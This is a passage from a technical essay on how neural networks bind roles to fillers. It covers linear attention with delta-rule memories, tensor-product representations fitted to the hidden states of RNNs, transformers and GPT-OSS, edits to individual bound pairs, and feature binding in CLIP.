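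xᵀMy = cᵀMa + cᵀMt + sᵀMa + sᵀMt.

The first term measures how well the contents match, for instance whether a question about a place is paired with the name of a country. The second is larger for certain tags, whatever the tag in the question, and the third is larger for certain contents, whatever tag they carry. Only the last term compares the two tags.

Suppose the two middle terms are zero, the content term is 1 for France and 1.5 for Thailand, and the tag term is 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a question about Alice, France scores 5 and Thailand 1.5, so softmax gives France a weight of 0.97. If an experimenter swaps the countries' tags but leaves their content unchanged, the scores become 1 and 5.5, France's weight drops to 0.01, and the answer changes to Thailand.

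The tag term has the same form as the similarity that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt measured with their matrix H. The model stores the tag by addition and matches it by multiplication. The product is a single number that affects only how much the head copies from a token, so it is not a bound vector.

In linear attention, however, an additive tag can turn into a tensor-product role. Suppose the value matrix V keeps only the country from the sum a + t, and the key matrix K keeps only the tag. The token then adds

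(V a)⊗(K t)

to S. The token's residual stream contains the sum of a filler and a role, while the head's memory contains their product. Finding an additive tag in the residual stream therefore doesn't rule out multiplicative binding elsewhere in the model. In a softmax head, the country and the tag remain side by side as a separate value and key.

### Position as a phase

Multiplicative binding already exists by design in many transformers, in the way they represent position. Rotary position encoding groups the entries of every query and key into pairs and treats each pair as one complex number. At position m, it multiplies this number by e^(imθ), which rotates it by the angle mθ without changing its length. Each pair of entries has its own θ. For one pair, with the query at position n and the key at position m, the score is the real part of

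(q e^(inθ)) (k* e^(−imθ)) = q k* e^(i(n−m)θ),

where k* is the complex conjugate of k. The score depends only on the distance n − m. For example, let θ be 30 degrees and let q and k both be 1. A key at position 2 rotates by 60 degrees and a query at position 4 by 120 degrees, so the score is cos 60° = 0.5. Positions 102 and 104 give the same result.

*Attention as Binding* likens rotary encoding to the permutations and rotations that VSAs use to mark order. The closest match is a phase-based VSA, which binds by adding angles. The factors e^(iθ) for all the pairs of entries form a vector p. The entrywise power p^m can represent position m, and multiplying it entry by entry with the key k binds the key to that position. Rotary encoding performs exactly this multiplication. It applies the same rule to every key and can be inverted without noise.

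Rotary encoding binds each key to its position, but the model uses the bound key only to compute a score and never unbinds it. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values, so the head copies no position vector into the residual stream. The layers must therefore compute the direction for order that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found in the residual stream of Llama2-7B, rather than copy it from the rotary phases.

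Transformers also don't need this kind of binding to represent order. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no rotary encoding in any layer. According to codepointer, the model can do without it because most of its layers use a memory that fades with time, which already indicates how recent a token is.

### Memories that correct what they store

This fading memory is a descendant of linear attention. A plain sum of outer products works badly for long texts, because thousands of tokens have to share a small number of independent keys. It also has no way to replace a value. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, S returns the sum of both values for x. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the simple addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960:

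S ← S + β(v − S k)⊗k.

The memory looks up S k, the value it currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value v. The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If β is 1 and the keys have length 1, the memory returns exactly v for this key until the next write.

In the example with overlapping keys, France is already in the memory when Thailand arrives. The key at "Thailand" retrieves 0.8 times France, or (2.4, 0.8), so the rule writes the difference (−1.4, 1.2) under that key. Bob's query now returns exactly Thailand, (1, 2). But the correction also changes the result of Alice's query from France, (3, 1), to (1.88, 1.96), which is closer to Thailand than to France.

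Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) explain in *Gated Delta Networks* that each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between S k and v. If the two key-value pairs kept alternating, the errors would shrink towards zero and S would approach v₁⊗u₁ + v₂⊗u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the duals of the keys. Reading with the ordinary keys would then return the exact values. The delta rule would thus gradually build the duals into the memory, so the query would not need them, but a text that states each fact once allows only one update per pair.

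The delta rule improves results in practice. Schlag and colleagues tested models on lists of 40 key-value pairs with only 20 different keys, so later pairs often replaced earlier values. Models with the delta rule learned to return the latest value, while those that added outer products failed. In small language models tested on Wikipedia articles, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 38.3 with plain addition, 35.5 with the delta rule, and 34.1 for an ordinary transformer.

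The delta rule corrects only what the current key retrieves, so it is slow to clear a memory full of outdated pairs. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh add a second number between 0 and 1, α, which fades the whole memory before each correction:

S ← αS + β(v − αS k)⊗k.

The result is called Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that α weakens every stored pair, including those that are still useful. The table shows how often models with 1.3 billion parameters retrieved an item hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. Mamba2 weakens its stored pairs but does not correct them.

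| Model | Fades | Corrects | Passkey | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | No | Yes | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba2 | Yes | No | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

The combination does best on two of the three tasks. But even Gated DeltaNet usually failed to return the long identifier, although it retrieved such identifiers 84.2 per cent of the time from texts half as long.

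*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) went further with Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each entry of the key its own rate of fading, so part of the memory can last much longer than the rest (*KDA+*, 2026). A 48-billion-parameter model that combined these layers with softmax layers outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. codepointer describes further tests from the same work, in which small models had to reproduce a sequence in reverse, recall the value for one of many keys, or track a stack. Kimi Delta Attention did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length, and Mamba2 scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens.

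Moonshot AI then used the method on a much larger scale. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka reports that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, as do 69 layers of its successor, K3.1 Pro. Each of these layers in K3 has 96 heads, and each head has a 128-by-128 matrix that serves as an outer-product memory, so the model contains 6,624 such memories.

These layers use the same operations as a TPR. A head binds a value to a key by an outer product, superposes the results in one table and unbinds them with a query. But the delta-rule updates don't preserve all of a TPR's algebra. In a TPR, the order in which pairs are added makes no difference, and subtracting f⊗r removes only that pair. In a delta-rule memory, the stored form of a pair depends on what was stored before and after it. If Bob's country had been stored first and Alice's second, Alice's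 would be exact and Bob's distorted. Subtracting a pair's original outer product would therefore usually leave a remainder.

What the pairs are is also an open question. A head could bind a country to a person or each word to the word before it, and the equations would be the same. The language models in which researchers found binding tags and pointers all use softmax attention, so those results may not carry over to Kimi K3, although its 24 other layers do use softmax. The fixed memories have only 128 independent keys per head for contexts of up to a million tokens, so they cannot reliably return one exact token from far back, and codepointer gives this as the reason for keeping the softmax layers.

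### A tensor-product program for a transformer

The equations for linear attention show that a head can store role–filler pairs, but not how a whole network could use them to manipulate symbols. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a modified transformer that does this. The researchers wrote a symbolic program and a compiler that converts it into the transformer's weights, without any training.

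The program completes patterns from a single example. If the prompt shows "B V D E" becoming "D E V B" and then gives "F G H V K L", the network must output "K L V F G H". It must infer that the strings on either side of V swap places, even though the new strings have different lengths.

Each token's residual stream has a separate block of numbers, called a register, for each of several variables, including the token's symbol, position, prompt region and field (its slot in the pattern). Smolensky and colleagues describe this as a tensor product representation (TPR) with the variables as roles and their values as fillers. The role and filler vectors are one-hot, so the TPR is a concatenation of the registers.

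Each rule in the program has a condition and an action. Under one rule, a symbol in the new question that also occurs in the example question gets the same field as the earlier occurrence. This is how the network assigns the same function to the two V's. Attention carries out the rule. The query lists the values that the condition requires, the key lists the values a token has, and their dot product counts the matches. If a condition mentions three variables, the head ignores tokens that score 2 and selects the first token that scores 3. It then copies the required value from that token and overwrites the old value in the register.

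The network used 29 rules, each in its own layer, and completed all of the first 1,000 examples in each of four test sets. Ordinary networks trained on the same task performed poorly on three of these sets, which differed from their training data. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language can express any computable function.

The construction shows that attention can run a symbolic program on tensor-product representations, but it requires several changes to the standard transformer. The network has no feed-forward layers, its attention selects one token or none, and it can repeat a block of layers until a condition holds. During generation, it also passes the whole residual stream on to the next token, whereas an ordinary language model passes on only the chosen token. Smolensky and colleagues say that their result concerns what transformers can compute, not what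 they can learn. Some of their evidence suggests that training produces a different program, or at least a more compact one, because the transformers that learned the task had far fewer than 29 layers.

In Smolensky and colleagues' network, a shared region label binds tokens in the same region of the prompt to one another. They regard the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found in a trained model as the same kind of label. The network also binds variables to values within each token by a tensor product, but the tags are not evidence for this second kind of binding. To look for it, Smolensky and colleagues propose fitting a linearly-transformed TPR to a trained transformer's residual stream, queries, keys and values.

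## Fitting tensor products to hidden states

A researcher looking for a linearly transformed TPR in a trained network needs filler and role vectors, which aren't known in advance. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to learn them from the network. The method then replaces the network's own vectors with the fitted TPR and checks whether the network still gives the right answers.

### The procedure

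Their simplest example is a gated recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that "Q M Z" becomes "Z M Q". An encoder turns the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order.

The researchers first chose candidate fillers and roles. They used the letters as fillers and tried five schemes for the roles: position from the left, position from the right, both positions together (the "bidirectional" scheme), the letter's two neighbours, and a single role shared by every letter. The last scheme is a bag of words, which records the letters but not their order.

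They then fit the equation

x ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₖ⊗rₖ) + b,

where x is the encoder's vector for a list of k letters. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the offset b to make the squared error as small as possible. Finally, for lists outside the training set, they give the decoder the fitted vector instead of the real one. The approximation accuracy is the percentage of lists for which the decoder, with its weights unchanged, produces the whole correct output. This is more informative than the squared error, because a small error could still fall on exactly the numbers that the decoder needs.

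Bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of at least 99.98 per cent in all ten networks that McCoy and colleagues trained. Roles counted from the right did nearly as well. Roles counted from the left did badly, although they describe a list just as completely, so the equation can fail even with sensible roles. The bidirectional scheme could succeed even if the network used only positions from the right, because training can give the same vector to all roles that share a position from the right. A good fit shows that the chosen roles contain enough information, but they may contain more than the network represents.

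### Earlier fits to recurrent networks

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with recurrent networks that processed lists of digits. For a network that copied its input, bidirectional roles gave 99 per cent accuracy and a bag of words gave almost zero. A bag of words gave 89 per cent for a network that sorted the digits, close to the best scheme, presumably because sorting does not depend on the original order. When the encoder and decoder both ran in two directions, no scheme exceeded 18 per cent on copying, although the networks themselves copied 83 per cent of the lists correctly.

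They also replaced the tensor product in the fitted equation with two operations from later VSAs. The table gives the approximation accuracy for a network that reversed its input.

| Binding operation in the fit | Length of filler and role vectors | Roles from the right | Bidirectional roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% |
| Elementwise product | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
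| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% |

These results don't support the conclusion that the network's code resembles an elementwise product more than a convolution. With 60 numbers, convolution could have reached 96.4 per cent under the bidirectional scheme too, by reusing the role vectors learned for positions from the right. It must therefore have scored 6.6 per cent because training failed to find a good solution that exists.

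The success of the elementwise product at length 60 is also weak evidence that the network multiplies anything, because a product of this length can fit any code that adds up one vector per digit-position pair. Ten digits in six positions make 60 pairs, so each pair can have its own entry. Suppose a digit's vector has a 1 in the entries for its six pairs and zeros elsewhere, and a position's vector has a 1 in the entries for its ten pairs and zeros elsewhere. Their product has a single 1, in the entry for that digit in that position, and W can map it to any vector.

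In the same work, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to four sentence encoders of the time. A bag of words fit nearly as well as any scheme that included word order. They suspected that the encoders' training tasks rarely required word order.

A bad fit can also mean that the researchers guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, had a second network learn the roles. They studied a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. The best role scheme written by hand gave 44 per cent accuracy. The learned roles gave 94.8 per cent when each word could have a blend of up to 50 roles, and 92.4 per cent when each word had only one. However, the second network reads the command as it assigns the roles, so a word's role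 can depend on other words. This makes the equation more flexible and a good fit less surprising.

### Lists of letters and the vector at a full stop

In their 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to more architectures. They trained feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list. A standard transformer keeps one vector per letter, so they also built a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder can see only the vector at the first letter, which therefore has to hold the whole list. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99 per cent for 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3 per cent for the bottleneck transformer that reversed its input.

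A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues examined the vector at the full stop, the first token that can receive information from every word. They did this in seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more varied grammar.

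They first trained a separate transformer as a decoder to rebuild the text from the vector at the full stop. It reproduced all the simple sentences word for word, and usually more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences. Then they gave the decoder the fitted vectors instead. With suitable roles, it again reproduced all the simple sentences and was about as accurate on the lists as with the real vectors.

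For the complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained new decoders to write out each sentence's grammatical structure. So the full stop seems to store mainly word order.

The larger number of roles in a more elaborate scheme does not explain such differences. In the lists of nouns, for example, a scheme that used the preceding word as the role had 301 roles but did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which had 12.

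These results show that the information is present at the full stop in a regular form, but not that the language model uses it, because the decoder that used it was a new network.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test whether a model uses such a structure, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS itself as the decoder. They gave it six kinds of problem: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs whose output it had to predict, and English sentences to turn into the passive, the present tense or a question. They fitted tensor products to the vectors at every token of the problem in each of 25 layers, then replaced all those vectors with the fitted versions. They left only the vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt unchanged.

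The best role scheme assumed that each token holds several pairs. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped". Each word's role combines its own position in the structure with the position of the token holding it, so "spy" has one role in the vector at "helped" and another in the vector at "poet". With these roles, accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. GPT-OSS solved 76 per cent of the syllogisms, 94 per cent of the passives and more than 96 per cent of the problems in every other task.

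Schemes in which each token's vector represented only that token did worse, so the model must use information about earlier words held in the vectors at later tokens. In the language tasks, roles based on word order did almost as well as grammatical roles, and the accuracy of the fits alone did not show which kind the model relies on.

### Editing one pair at a time

Replacing whole vectors doesn't test whether the parts of the TPR mean anything to the network. Soulos and colleagues therefore introduced "constituent surgery", which edits a single pair. If x is the network's vector for "Q M Z", then

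x − W(f_Z⊗r₃) + W(f_U⊗r₃)

should act as its vector for "Q M U". The experiments on binding tags copied vectors from another text or averaged over many texts. Here the edit comes from the fitted equation, so the equation has to predict how every number in the vector changes.

In the letter networks that use a single vector, these edits almost always worked. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 tests of each, and the average success rate was 0.903. The table gives some of them.

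| Edit | What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | Filler | 97.8% |
| Make a program call its other function | Filler | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | Roles | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | Roles | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Roles | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | Roles | 89.2% |
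| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | Roles | 95.8% |

In the examples of the last edit, the model must also change a verb from singular to plural, because the clause now describes a different noun.

These edits changed the vectors at every token where the fitted scheme predicts a trace of the word. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the vectors at the word's own token, edits to fillers still worked almost as well, but edits to roles worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to keep a word's identity mostly at its own token and to spread information about structure across many tokens. In LLaMA, by contrast, swapping the tags at two countries was enough to swap their owners. Moving an adjective also shifts the positions of the words in between, which may be why it leaves more traces.

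A further experiment compared grammar with word order. Consider two edits that each move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

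If the model represented only word order, either edit would work on either kind of sentence. In the present-tense task, each edit worked every time on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. The difference was smaller for some sentences with relative clauses, where matched edits worked at least 98 per cent of the time and mismatched edits worked up to 61 per cent of the time. The model therefore represents grammatical roles here, though perhaps mixed with word order.

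### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues relate these results to an old dispute in cognitive science. Eliminativists hold that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, an intermediate view that Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks approach a symbol system in some limit but implement it only approximately in practice. The researchers leave open whether the limit involves size, training, precision or something else.

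McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a TPR plus deviations from it. One reason is that the edits to GPT-OSS usually work but not always. The other is that the decoder, which had trained only on real vectors, rebuilt 96% of the complex sentences from the fitted vectors but only 71% from the real ones, taken at the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer. They think the decoder had learned to rely on the TPR, and the fit removed the deviations.

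That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison also favours the fitted vectors because DISCOVER computes them from the actual words of the sentence and their positions. If the model's vector had lost the seventh word, the fitted vector would put it back. The result shows that the decoder responds to the regular part of the vector, but some of the 25-point improvement may come from information that was missing from the original.

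The result also leaves open whether the language model uses the deviations. The decoder only had to recover the words, so any other information in the vector could only interfere with that task. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations could be useful, for instance by letting a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge. The failed edits are also ambiguous, because an imperfect choice of roles would cause failures even in a network with exact symbols.

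### How much the equation can fit

Limitivism assumes that the structure is a TPR. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit does not reveal which VSA a network uses, because the equation covers all the major ones. This generality can be useful, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the same filler–role form to account for existing methods of interpreting models. But the equation also covers codes that have little to do with VSAs, and a short derivation shows which ones.

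Let the entries of a role vector r be ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The table f⊗r has the columns ρ₁f, ρ₂f and so on, and W can be cut into blocks W₁, W₂, …, one for each column. The pair then contributes

W(f⊗r) = ρ₁W₁f + ρ₂W₂f + … = A_r f, where A_r = ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + …

The equation gives each role a matrix, A_r, and applies it to the filler. If there are at least as many role dimensions as roles, each role can have its own one-hot vector. A_r is then one of the blocks of W and can be chosen independently of the other roles' matrices.

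If there are also at least as many filler dimensions as fillers, the fillers can be one-hot too, and the equation can describe any lookup table that assigns a vector to each role-filler pair.

The table shows how close the actual fits came to this.

| Fit | Fillers / dimensions | Roles / dimensions | What the equation allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, positions from the right (2018) | 10 / 20 | 6 / 20 | A free vector for each pair |
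| Letters, bidirectional roles | 26 / 20 | 21 / 20 | Slightly less |
| Lists of nouns, bidirectional roles | 300 / 300 | 12 / 100 | A free vector for each pair |
| Simple sentences | 96 / 100 | 3 / 100 | A free vector for each pair |
| Python programs in GPT-OSS | – / 100 | 3,771 / 50 | Maps built from 50 shared blocks |

For the lists and simple sentences, a good fit on familiar pairs shows that the contributions add together, but it isn't evidence for or against multiplication. Adding requires a noun in second place to contribute the same vector whatever the other nouns are. A network could easily have violated this, for example by changing a word's contribution according to its neighbours. The equation fitted 100,000 training lists with 3,600 vectors, one for each of the 300 nouns in each of the 12 roles.

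The fits to GPT-OSS are more demanding because between 1,130 and 3,771 roles share 50 dimensions in every task except arithmetic, which has 185. The roles' maps cannot all be independent, so the good fit is evidence of regularities across roles as well as of additivity.

The derivation also explains a result from 2018. McCoy and colleagues varied the number of role dimensions when they fitted a network that reversed lists of up to six digits. They held the product of filler and role dimensions at 60, and accuracy was 14 per cent with three role dimensions, 37 with four, 67 with five and 99 with six. Using more than six did not improve their other fits either. At six, each position already has a free map, so more dimensions cannot improve the fit. The low scores below six suggest that no position's map is a weighted sum of the others. Linearly independent roles would produce this pattern,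 but so would six separate slots.

### Pairs left out of the fit

A lookup table can fit familiar pairs but can't predict the vector of a new pair, so McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fit. For the letter networks, for example, they fitted the equation without any list that had A in first place or C in third, then tested it on lists that did.

They compared the results with the best score possible if the network's vectors had no regularity to exploit. Suppose the test list is "A M C D Q W" and the fitting data never had A first, C third or D fourth. The fit can still place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three places, and only one of the six arrangements is right. With n new letter-position pairs, the chance of success is 1/n!, or 1/2 for two pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four.

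To succeed, the fit must share information across fillers. The map A_r for a role is fitted only on the fillers that appear in that role. These determine the contribution of a filler new to that role only if its vector is a weighted sum of theirs, which is never the case when every filler has its own dimension.

McCoy and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which forces fillers to share the remaining dimensions. They ran validation tests on full-stop vectors from three models, with five new pairs in each text. Accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it, compared with a baseline below 1 per cent.

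In the final tests, the fits to full-stop vectors clearly beat the baseline in all seven models, except in some first layers. The fits also clearly beat it for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS and for all the letter networks except the standard transformer that interleaved letters. In the earlier check on an artificial encoder that gave each pair a random vector, the method could not extend to new pairs. Together, these results are strong evidence against pure lookup.

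Arithmetic is the exception in GPT-OSS. On validation problems with two new pairs, the fit reached only 43 per cent even with the penalty, below the baseline of 50. That baseline is too low for arithmetic, because swapping the factors in an expression like a × b + c doesn't change the answer, so any guess at their order is correct.

McCoy and colleagues say that such failures could come from noise or other factors unrelated to binding. One likely factor is the small number of digits. They left three digits out of each position, so the fit had only seven of the ten to learn each map from. If the vectors for the digits span more than seven dimensions, seven examples cannot determine what the other three contribute. For nouns in a list, hundreds of examples remained in every position. The arithmetic result is therefore not good evidence that GPT-OSS stores each digit–position pair separately.

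A more important limit of the held-out tests is that the researchers hid pairs only from the fitted equation. The networks' own training data included those pairs, or could have. The tests therefore show that the vectors a network has learned follow a common rule, but not that the network would apply the rule to a pair that is new to it.

Networks often fail that harder test. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop regular vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. Its trained vectors have regular relations, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, but if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would be arbitrary. These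 experiments establish systematic binding only for familiar pairs, while binding in VSAs also covers new ones.

### An added tag also fits

The equation can even describe a tag that is added to a filler. Put an extra 1 at the front of each vector and bind (1, f) with (1, r). For red = (1, 2) and square = (1, 0), this gives

(1, 1, 2)⊗(1, 1, 0) = rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0).

Below the top left corner, the first column contains the vector for red, (1, 2). To the right of the corner, the first row contains the vector for square, (1, 0). A matrix W that reads only these four entries and adds the two vectors returns (2, 2), or red + square. W gives no weight to the four cells at the lower right, which contain the true products.

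An additive code would also do well on held-out pairs, because the fit can estimate the filler's and role's contributions from other combinations. So neither a good fit nor the 1/n! test can rule out an additive code.

When one vector holds a whole list, the decoder can still recover the order, which rules out a sum of tagged letters because such a sum would lose the order. The bag-of-words fits also fail in the order-sensitive tasks, which is further evidence against such a sum.

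This argument doesn't apply to the standard transformers in the letter tasks, whose vectors each needed to hold only one pair. These transformers encode position by adding a position vector to each letter vector, so an encoder that passed its input vectors on unchanged would achieve a perfect fit.

GPT-OSS is an intermediate case. Its vectors hold traces of several words, but the model can also attend to other tokens, so its correct answers don't prove that any single vector preserves the pairing. Each token could contain its own word, an additive tag and an unordered trace of the words before it. Moving a word requires editing many tokens, which counts against the simplest version of this, in which a single tag at the word's own token holds all the structure.

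A variation on constituent surgery, in which the edit computed for one word is applied to another, could settle whether the code is additive or multiplicative. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the edit adds W(f⊗r′) − W(f⊗r), where f is "polite" and r and r′ are its old and new roles. In an additive code, this difference is the same for every word, so the edit computed for "tall" would move "polite" just as well. That edit would work badly in a multiplicative code unless the two words had similar vectors.

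In other language models, the role-swap vectors of Qin and colleagues already suggest that names and roles combine at least roughly by addition.

### The codes that remain

The experiments narrow the possibilities, though by different amounts in different networks.

| Possible code | Where the evidence excludes it | Where it remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Order-sensitive letter tasks and texts at full stops | Sorting networks |
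| Sum of fillers and additive tags | Single vectors from which a decoder recovers the order | – |
| An unrelated vector for each pair | Most fits tested on new pairs | Arithmetic in GPT-OSS |
| One additive tag per token | – | Standard transformers in the letter tasks |
| Separate subspace for each role | – | All networks with a good fit |
| Convolution or another compressed product | – | All networks with a good fit |

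Separate subspaces keep the fillers apart, as slots do, whereas a compressed product puts them all in the same space, where they interfere.

Most of these networks had enough room to avoid compression. The 2018 recurrent networks represented each digit by 10 numbers and stored lists of up to six digits in vectors of 60 numbers, exactly enough to hold six digits separately. The 2026 letter networks had 64 numbers for six letters, and the language models had between 1,600 and 5,376 for lists of at most five nouns. A network with this much room has no obvious reason to learn anything like convolution.

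A researcher can distinguish the two codes from the fitted equation alone by computing A_r for every role, counting the dimensions that each map's outputs occupy, and comparing the total with the number of dimensions they occupy together. Six positions that each use 10 dimensions occupy 60 together if their subspaces are separate. If they occupy only 20, the positions share space, and the network must be using some form of compressed binding. No linear operation could then recover all six fillers exactly without more information about what they might be. The onion code in the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues would also show this overlap, so a researcher who found it would still have to test how the network reads the fillers out.

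## Multiplicative structure when a whole scene is packed into one vector

The sharpest test of VSA-like binding is whether a single vector can represent a whole scene. Adding tags to features is enough to pair red with square when the two are in separate tokens, but the pairing is lost when all the features are in one vector. A network that can still distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle must combine the features nonlinearly. The vectors at full stops that McCoy and colleagues studied represent whole sentences, but a language model can still attend to the earlier words. Models that match pictures with captions are a cleaner case, because they compare one vector for the picture with one for the caption.

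### CLIP and the swapped caption

CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures so that each picture's vector has a high cosine with its caption's vector. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on matching pictures of two objects to either the correct caption or one with the objects' attributes swapped. CLIP matched the correct caption 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three sets of images, barely better than guessing.

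The vectors do contain information about which colour belongs to which object. For each kind of object, such as the cube, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the vector. In scenes with two objects, the probes were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time for pictures and at least 99 per cent for captions. The researchers compare this with 12 per cent for random guessing among eight colours, but guessing between the two colours present would already score about 50 per cent. In scenes with many objects, accuracy fell to around 60 per cent for pictures but stayed above 80 per cent for captions.

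These scores don't show that CLIP binds by a general rule. A probe for the cube can output "red" only if its training data included red cubes, so the test scenes must have been new combinations of objects that had appeared in training.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, held out the objects themselves by leaving some of the 24 pairings of eight colours and three shapes out of training. For a picture with two objects, the model had to pick the correct label, such as "red cube", from five options, two of which combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other. Unmodified CLIP scored 31 per cent on the held-out pairs, where guessing would give 20. After further training on the other pairs, it scored 87 per cent on those and 0.25 per cent on the held-out ones. Nearly all its errors had either the colour or the shape right, so it was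 probably choosing the swapped labels, most of which were familiar from training.

Lewis and colleagues also replaced the text encoder with engineered binding operations. They learned a vector for each word, combined the vectors with a fixed operation, and trained the result to match CLIP's image vectors. On held-out pairs, elementwise multiplication scored 0.13 per cent and circular convolution 0.28 per cent. Evidently, a systematic rule for combining word vectors doesn't help if the image vectors don't follow it too.

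A role–filler formula did better, at 20 per cent, but that is only chance level. It represents "red cube" as

adjective∗red + noun∗cube,

where ∗ is circular convolution. This binds red to the role of adjective and cube to the role of noun, but only adds red to cube. Such a label cannot solve the task. If the match is a dot product with the image vector, preferring "red cube" to "red sphere" means that cube scores higher than sphere. For the other object in the picture, a yellow sphere, the model must prefer "yellow sphere" to "yellow cube", which requires the opposite. It can therefore label at most one of the two objects correctly.

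### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for the structure that lets linear probes succeed on CLIP. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. They tried to rebuild each scene's vector by adding the vectors of its two objects. For comparison, they also added vectors for the separate features, which gives a bag of features with no binding. The table gives the share of the variation between scenes that each sum explains, with separate estimates for the first and second object. The pictures show coloured animals.

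| Encoder | Sum of features | Sum of objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 84% | 92% |
| CLIP, pictures | 71% | 84% |
| Untrained, captions | 56% | 69% |
| Untrained, pictures | 34% | 53% |

The features present explain most of the variation, and the objects explain about ten percentage points more. The probes depend on this small addition. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors from CLIP's caption vectors, new probes could hardly identify the features but still identified the objects 99 per cent of the time. For pictures, object accuracy fell only from 96 to 85 per cent. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced object accuracy to almost zero for both captions and pictures.

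The double difference would detect what remains after subtracting the features, so CLIP does more than add colours to shapes. But this alone is weak evidence of learned binding, since probes on an untrained image encoder identified 71 per cent of the objects. Presumably any nonlinear network mixes the features to some extent.

The object vectors can also be used to edit a scene's vector. In tests of CLIP on pictures of coloured shapes, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's always produced a vector whose nearest neighbour was the intended scene, provided that the two original objects shared no feature. If they shared a colour or a shape, the success rate fell to 38 per cent. Shared features would make no difference in an exact sum of bound pairs, because subtracting one pair would leave the other intact. The sum is therefore only approximate, and it is least accurate for scenes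 whose objects share features, where binding is hardest.

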